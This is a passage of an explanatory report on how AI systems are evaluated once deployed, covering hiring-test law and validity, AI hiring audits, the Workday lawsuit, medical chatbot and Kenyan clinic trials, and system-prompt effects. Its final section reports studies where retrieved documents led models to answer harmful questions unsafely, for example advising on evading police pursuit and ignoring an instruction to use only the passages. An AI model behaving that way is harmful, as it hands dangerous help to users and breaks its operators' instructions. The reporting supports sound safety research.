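They probably are, but the federal government has turned against them. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), described the Guidelines as "still in effect today" and then concluded that their validation requirement is unlawful. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Disparate-impact liability makes an employer answerable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if the employer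 did not intend it.)

The office's main argument is constitutional. It reasons that if employers can be liable for unequal results, they will hire by race to avoid being sued. It also objects to the paperwork, because a study comparing scores with performance has to document 34 items that the Guidelines class as essential, which the office considers far more than the statute demands. The office reads the statute as requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, with aptitude tests presumed to be job-related.

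Other agencies have followed. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in a rule that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, as Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rescission had been reported by early December.

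Employers would still need evidence after repeal. The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Title VII requires an employer to demonstrate that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Repeal would remove the EEOC's detailed account of when somebody else's study is good enough, and courts would have to decide that themselves. The National Law Review adds that other agencies could keep using the Guidelines, and the Labor Department has its own copy.

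A legal presumption that tests are job-related also isn't evidence that a particular test is any good. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, says that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She is defending the law that the opinion attacks, but an employer who simply wants competent staff needs the answer too.

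### Why a small local study can mislead

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that a test's validity depended heavily on the workplace. The same test for the same job correlated well with performance at one firm and hardly at all at the next, so they advised every employer to run its own study. Schmidt and Hunter (1977), in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization*, argued that much of this variation was sampling error. The studies were small, and the results of small studies differ by chance even when they measure the same thing.

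A correlation of 0 means that test scores and job performance are unrelated, and 1 means that scores predict performance perfectly. If the true correlation is 0.3 at every firm, about 60% of the people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for a useless test. That advantage is modest but valuable to an employer that hires many people.

Now suppose that a firm tests 30 employees. The Guidelines generally treat a test as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. With 30 people, the sample correlation must be at least 0.36 to reach that level on the usual two-sided test. Because of chance, the sample correlation will fall anywhere between −0.07 and 0.60 in 95% of such studies, and it will reach 0.36 in only about 36% of them.

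| Employees in the study | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 18% |
| 85 | 80% | 45% |
| 200 | 99% | 81% |

If 20 firms each studied 30 employees, about seven would conclude that the test worked and 13 would find no significant relationship, even though the firms did not differ. The seven would also overstate the correlation, because each would report 0.36 or more. Pooling the 20 studies gives a sample of 600 and a confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.37, so any of the firms would learn more from the pooled result than from its own.

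The example assumes that the true correlation is the same everywhere, which is the point in dispute. But even if it varies, pooled evidence can be more accurate than a local study. Suppose true correlations differ between firms with a standard deviation of 0.10. A firm that adopts the pooled average will typically be wrong by about 0.10, while one that relies on its own 30 employees will typically be wrong by about 0.17. With 300 employees, the local study's error drops to about 0.05, and the firm should trust its own data more than the pooled average.

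Schmidt and Hunter proposed that an employer combine both kinds of evidence by starting from the distribution of results at other employers and updating it with its own result. In this example, a firm with 30 employees would give its own study about a quarter of the weight, and a firm with 300 a little over three-quarters.

This is a much stronger argument for using outside evidence than the cost of local validation, which was a concern for small hospitals using the sepsis alarm. Even a firm that could study its 30 employees for free would do better to rely mostly on the pooled result.

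### Replies to validity generalisation

The pooled argument holds only if the variation between employers is small, and critics have pointed out that small studies are also bad at revealing real variation. Finding no significant differences between 20 firms with 30 employees each does not show that the firms are alike. Hunter and Schmidt themselves later found that the type of job matters a good deal. In their 1998 summary, the validity of general mental ability tests ranged from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. An employer borrowing evidence therefore needs, at a minimum, evidence from jobs of similar complexity.

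American courts have sometimes required more than that. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), a federal appeals court refused to let a company use validity generalisation to justify its test for clerical staff, because the company's expert had never visited the office or studied the jobs. The judges wanted evidence that the jobs were similar to those in the research. This requirement is close to the second condition in section 7. A small firm can meet it much more easily than it can carry out a validity study, since someone can analyse a job that only three people hold.

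Selective reporting can also bias a pool of studies. McDaniel, Rothstein and Whetzel (2006), in *Publication Bias*, examined validity results reported by four test vendors and found signs of selective reporting in the data from two of them. If vendors leave out disappointing studies, adding more of their studies makes the average more precise without making it more accurate.

The most serious reply is that psychologists may have overestimated for decades how well hiring tests predict job performance. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, whose test scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. That lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much.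 Those researchers had taken the size of the adjustment from firms that hired people using the test, then applied it to studies of existing employees whom firms had mostly chosen in other ways. Those employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' do, so the correlation needs little adjustment.

Sackett and colleagues removed the adjustment where they thought it unjustified, which lowered the estimate for general mental ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42 and was the highest. They also stressed how much validity varies around these averages. For structured interviews, they estimated that it lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings.

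In a 2023 reply in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Oh, Le and Roth argued that a firm's existing employees can be considerably more alike than its applicants even if the firm never used the test, because it hired them using other methods related to the test. Leaving the figures unadjusted would then understate validity. Sackett and colleagues responded that this effect would be large only under conditions that seldom occur. Most of the original studies did not record how varied their applicants were, so the disagreement is partly about how to fill in missing data and will be hard to settle.

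Both sides still rely on pooled evidence. If anything, the lower figures weaken the case for small local studies, because a weaker relationship is harder to detect. The raw correlation an employer observes is lower still, because supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance. With a correlation of 0.2, a study of 30 employees would detect the relationship only 18% of the time.

But the dispute exposes a risk that the small-sample argument leaves out. Adding studies reduces sampling error but not an error that all the studies share. If Sackett and colleagues are right, everyone who relied on 0.51 was wrong in the same direction, and a hundred more studies adjusted in the same way would have made them more confident without correcting the error.

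### Whether AI hiring tools resemble ability tests

Results from ability tests carry over to other employers as well as they do partly because the tests change so little. Every applicant gets the same kinds of question and the same scoring, so the second employer is using the test that researchers studied. The tests measure abilities that many jobs require, and researchers compare the scores with performance at work. Hundreds of studies also let researchers estimate how much the tests' validity differs between workplaces.

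An AI hiring tool can be much like a conventional test if it is a timed game or a recorded interview with fixed questions and a frozen scoring model. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022) trained models to judge personality from video interviews and tested them on other groups of people. Models trained on observers' ratings carried over better to those groups than models trained on interviewees' ratings of themselves. This finding concerns personality ratings, though, so an employer would still need evidence that such ratings predict performance in its jobs.

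A program that ranks CVs has fewer of these features. Its input is whatever applicants write, which has changed since many began using chatbots to write their CVs. Its ranking may depend on the wording of the job advertisement and on settings the employer controls. The supplier can also replace the underlying model at any time, so an old study may describe a product that no longer exists.

Some suppliers build a separate model for each customer. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined what 18 suppliers of algorithmic assessments said publicly about their products. Many offered to tailor the assessment using data on the customer's own employees, and few published much about validity. When the model is tailored, a study at one customer covers a different model from the one the next customer will get, but it can still provide evidence about the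 supplier's method. If the supplier had built 50 such models and published how well each predicted performance, a new customer could estimate the chance that its own model would work.

Tailoring also brings back the small-sample problem. Suppose a supplier compares 20 characteristics of a firm's employees with their performance, and none is really related to it. If the characteristics are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear related to performance at the 5% significance level. The Guidelines warned in 1978 against picking a few predictors out of many and against weights calculated from a single sample. Their remedies were a large sample and cross-validation, checking the result on people who were not in the original data. Developers of machine learning models do the same with held-out data, but if all the data come from one employer, the check shows only that the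 model works there.

If the supplier trained a hiring tool on which applicants recruiters shortlisted, a high score means a recruiter would probably have liked the applicant. The tool's scores might match recruiters' choices at every company that buys it and still be no help in finding people who are good at the job. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had the same flaw, as it learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

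A buyer can't apply the case for pooled evidence to a CV-ranking program just because the program is also a selection test. Someone first has to show that the tool is stable, that it predicts performance, and that its validity does not differ much between employers. Most AI hiring tools have no published record like the one that allowed Schmidt and Hunter to make that case for ability tests.

### New York City's bias audits

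New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median.

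The city's rules allow an employer to rely on an audit built on other employers' data only if it gave the auditor historical data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. If too little historical data exists for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.

The allowance for new users is sensible, since a firm that has never used a tool has no results of its own. Pooling also helps small employers, whose impact ratios can shift with a single hire. If a firm hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.7, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The federal Guidelines likewise allow evidence about a test's impact elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable.

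The weakness is in the allowance for existing users, because the rules do not say how much of the pooled data must come from the employer or require a separate result for that employer. In a hypothetical audit of 50,000 men and 50,000 women across many firms, the tool selects 30% of the men and 27% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.90. One firm contributes 500 men and 500 women, of whom the tool selects 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.60. That firm may publish the 0.90 and comply with the law. The auditor has more than enough data from the firm to reveal the problem, but those data barely affect the total.

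Unlike section 7 of the Guidelines, the city's test does not require the jobs to be similar. A warehouse could rely on an audit based mostly on applications to banks. The law also sets no minimum ratio. It requires no evidence that the tool predicts performance, and a program that picked applicants at random would do very well in a bias audit.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an outsider can't distinguish a firm that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a bad result also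 has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published audits could show better results than the average tool would.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants seldom know that a program rejected them and cannot see how it treated anyone else.

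### Mobley v. Workday

Under both the Guidelines and the New York law, the duty falls mainly on the employer, but a lawsuit in California may extend it to the supplier. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its recruitment software. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

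In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed the traditional task of screening out applicants to its software. A company does not become an agent by selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates, but Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions and says its customers remain in control.

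In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who were denied employment recommendations through Workday's platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its customers used the software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include people whose applications went through HiredScore, an AI product that Workday bought after the lawsuit began. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

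Workday had objected that the applicants were too different to group together because they had applied to different employers for different jobs. Judge Lin thought the effect of Workday's recommendation system was a common question that she could address for all of them. Her ruling was provisional, and the objection may still succeed. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with a supplier telling a new customer that results pooled from all its other customers will hold for the new one.

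If the agency theory survives, suppliers will have a stronger reason to look for bias across their customers. One employer may see too few older applicants to detect a small disadvantage, while a supplier with millions of applications could detect it easily. Employers would remain responsible, because an agent's liability does not remove that of the firm it acts for.

The federal retreat from the Guidelines has little direct effect on the age claim. The Guidelines never applied to age discrimination, which has its own statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel left disparate-impact claims under that statute out of its opinion.

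## Medical chatbots that pass tests and the people who consult them

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom decides what to tell it and what to do with the answer. A supplier can test the model alone by giving it a complete written case and marking its reply, and can also test it with users by having people consult it and marking what they decide. Language models have done very well alone on medical questions, but results with users have been mixed. In Britain, members of the public did no better with a chatbot than without one. In Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors with an AI assistant built on one of the same models.

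### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes a trial run from Oxford in 2024 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

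The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly.

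| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

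The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, which means that no more than about 48% of the control group named one. The control group and the model users did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, people chose the right level about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

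The drop from about 95% for the models alone to under 34.5% for their users may overstate the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so an answer that named more conditions was more likely to count. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well name more. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because people in both groups answered the same questions in the same way.

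The models alone identified the right place to seek help only 56% of the time on average, though this matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. A supplier could still have truthfully advertised that the models named the condition correctly 95% of the time.

The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave more out, so the trial could have erred in either direction.

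### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. Fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition, so at most about half of the conversations in which the model mentioned one led to a correct answer.

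Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant went on to mention further symptoms in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about these things because patients often don't know which details matter.

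Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. A model typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than they would have at random.

Some errors came from the models themselves. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues describe the two participants' messages as very similar, but only the second mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The first still reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity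 to light, which should have been enough for the model to at least ask how the headache started.

A product might prevent some of these failures by asking people questions before it advises them, as the imaginary Product B does when it asks a doctor for the patient's medicines and allergies. A downstream developer could try this by changing the product's instructions, but would have to test it with people to find out whether it worked.

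### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether quicker tests would have predicted the results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with how its users did on the matching scenario. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely unrelated to the users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

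The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, took the place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, much more often than the real people did.

The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher on choosing the level of care and no higher on naming conditions. These estimates rest on ten scenarios per model and have wide margins of error, so a modest relationship is still possible. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

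Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a diverse range of real users before release. A large supplier should be able to afford this. The participants in this trial cost £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more. If a supplier ran such a trial itself, it would still be a pre-deployment evaluation, but a much more informative one than an exam score.

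### Newer models

The trial tested chatbots from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Comparable results for the newer models are hard to find. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* had 6,360 participants and was completed in July 2025. Veeva lists the trial as a comparison of people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The university does not appear to have published the results.

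Two tests from 2026 cover newer systems, but neither involved real users. One tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January. According to the abstract of the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the case required.

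The test itself can cause part of such a failure. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same cases in two formats. The models gave the right advice 70% of the time when the question resembled a real user's, and 64% when they had to answer in a fixed format. One fixed-format prompt required a single letter from A to D, even if the model would normally have asked a clarifying question first. A test without users can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

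Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations, which would address both losses in the Oxford conversations. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether users will do better too.

### The same advice for different people

Advice that is safe for one person may be risky for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, drew on Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. People with professional experience in the two fields invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once assuming a generic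 user and once given a particular user's profile.

For a generic user, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". When o3 rated the same answers using the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the average fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice stayed roughly the same. For users of low vulnerability, the answers scored at least as high as they did for a generic user.

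This is another case of the problem of a different mix of cases, but the mix is of types of people rather than types of task. If a debt charity's clients are mostly highly vulnerable, the advice they get would score about 3, even if the supplier correctly measured a score of 5 for a generic user.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by explaining their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score that o3 gave without seeing the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. On health topics, an average of 4.5 of the top five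 facts appeared in both.

The size of the gap is uncertain because no human experts checked o3's scores. After reading about a user's debts and illnesses, o3 might mark down any advice, even good advice. It also had 14 facts about each user, while the models had at most five, so an answer could lose points for leaving out facts the model was never given. The models had only one turn, so they could not ask a question and use the reply. Scores fell for all three models on both subjects, but o3 judged every answer, so any bias it had would affect all of them.

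### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and usually works without a doctor present. Penda built AI Consult into its medical records software. The tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

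In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by the panel, fell from about 57% to about 49%.

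The panel judged written records without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better, so some of the improvement may be in the notes alone. Two doctors rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. Since the raters did not know who was using the tool, their disagreement probably made its effect harder to detect.

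OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the doctors on the panel. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The study is therefore not independent, although its random assignment and blinded ratings leave less room for bias than an advertised accuracy figure does.

### The work of fitting the tool to the clinics

The result depended on Penda's work as well as OpenAI's model. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. For the new version, Penda made the checks automatic and wrote instructions that included Kenyan guidelines and local disease patterns. It adjusted the thresholds because clinicians would ignore red signals if there were too many, and stopped the tool from requesting tests that the clinics did not offer. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly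 for its speed, because it found that getting an answer in time to act on it mattered more than slower models' better performance on difficult questions.

Even so, the tool had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment in its first month. Clinicians who had it made 17% fewer errors in taking histories and 14% fewer in ordering tests, but the reductions in diagnostic errors (6%) and treatment errors (4%) could easily be due to chance. At the start, these clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the control group. Penda had also made the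 tool faster during the first month, which may explain part of the drop.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in that first month. In several red warnings, the tool had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Red warnings did not appear reliably at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these. A test of the model alone would have counted its advice as correct.

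Korom and colleagues describe Penda as an unusually strong setting for such a tool. It had used electronic records since 2017 and had already run a system of automatic reminders. A clinic that bought access to the same model without doing similar work would have little reason to expect the same reduction in errors.

### Whether patients got better

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, but about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

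A later trial used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

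After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted result was in the opposite direction, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before this trial began. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the warnings and triggered fewer over time. If that learning lasted, it would have narrowed the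 difference between the groups.

As in the earlier study, the tool improved the clinicians' recorded work. A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the warnings and partly followed 57%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may be a better guide than the earlier study to what happens when a clinic installs such a tool without promoting it.

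This trial was also more independent of the supplier. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the tool, but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit for patients, but weak evidence against a small one. It also provides little evidence about benefits confined to rare cases. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer an infant with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. Even if a few such cases mattered greatly to the children, they would hardly change the overall rate of treatment failure within 14 days.

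The review of FDA-cleared devices found that trials of medical AI rarely measure patients' health. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Few clinics could run a trial that large, so many clinics would probably have to pool their results, as employers have done with hiring tests. Penda's experience suggests that those clinics would also need to record how they introduced the tool and how often their clinicians acted on its warnings.

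## One language model built into different products

Penda's assistant and one of the chatbots in the Oxford trial both ran on GPT-4o, but Penda had written its own instructions for the model and chosen when the assistant's warnings would appear. A supplier tests a model in a configuration it chooses. A downstream developer then changes that configuration by adding instructions or documents, training the model further, or running it on another company's servers. Under the formula B = f(M, S, C), any of these changes could alter the product's behaviour. Experiments show that some do, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

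### Instructions

The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested its effect on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The first set produced a plain chatbot. The other three required the model, respectively, to ask for missing information before answering, to propose a plan for the user to approve, and to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest how to check the answer.

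Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. One of their scores, from 0 to 2, was for how well the answer helped the user to check it. These are the averages for the 12 questions that left out something the model needed to know:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
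| Propose a plan | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude to the top score on every question but made no difference to GPT-4o's scores. On these figures, a developer who wrote those instructions for Claude and later switched to GPT-4o would lose the whole benefit. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, though with 12 transcripts for each set of instructions, the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

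The GPT-4o result needs repeating, because the paper also includes an example conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o is given the last type of instructions and states its confidence, its assumptions and some ways to check. The model can follow such instructions at least sometimes, so the flat 0.33 may depend on the questions or the exact wording. Claude's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Claude earned points for doing what the instructions specified. No users took part, so the experiment can't show whether anybody would have checked an answer more carefully.

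Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the difference in Claude's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight features of interaction, such as whether the test rewards a model for clarifying a vague request. None scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. Only τ-bench, which tests models that use tools under a company's rules, received even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model works. Even WildBench, which takes its tasks from more than a million real chatbot conversations, marks only the model's final response.

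The researchers concede that they drew their eight features mostly from research on human-computer interaction and that specialists in other fields would have looked for different gaps. They also counted a feature only if the benchmark explicitly scored it. The audit therefore shows what these benchmarks leave out but gives no reason to doubt what they measure.

A developer can fill this gap with little effort by running a few dozen typical requests with both the old instructions and the new ones, and repeating the comparison whenever it changes the model. Twelve questions were enough to detect a change as large as Claude's, but would be too few to detect a small one.

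### Retrieved documents

Many products search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. Companies use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to make answers more accurate and up to date. One might expect it to make answers safer too, at least if the documents are harmless.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg and two universities, found that giving a model retrieved documents can make its answers less safe. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Another model judged which answers were unsafe. With documents, eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

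Harmful passages explain only a small part of this rise. In about 95% of cases, the search returned nothing that answered the harmful question. The right-hand column below covers only those cases.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | Unsafe answers with harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
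| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers at the same rate, so a developer comparing them on that figure would have had no reason to prefer either. With harmless documents, Llama was about 11 times as likely as Claude to give an unsafe answer. Gemma appears to improve with documents, but it was poor at using them and refused 22% of a set of harmless questions.

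An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless passages. In some, the model turned the information to harmful use, such as drawing on a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added knowledge of its own that it had withheld when it had no documents, even though it was told to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training does not fully carry over to summarising sources. However, the models also received different instructions when they had documents, so some of the effect may come from the instructions.

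In a later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the documents more carefully. They asked five fairly small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. All five gave unsafe answers most often when one of the passages they were given contained the answer. When the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and only Qwen-2.5's was clearly higher. Irrelevant passages led to the fewest unsafe answers, partly because the models replied that the documents did not contain the information.

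Harmless documents can therefore make a model less safe, but this seems to happen with fewer models than the Bloomberg study suggested. The questions used in the studies may explain some of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked about facts in particular Wikipedia articles, which a small model may not know, so it would have had less of its own dangerous knowledge to add.

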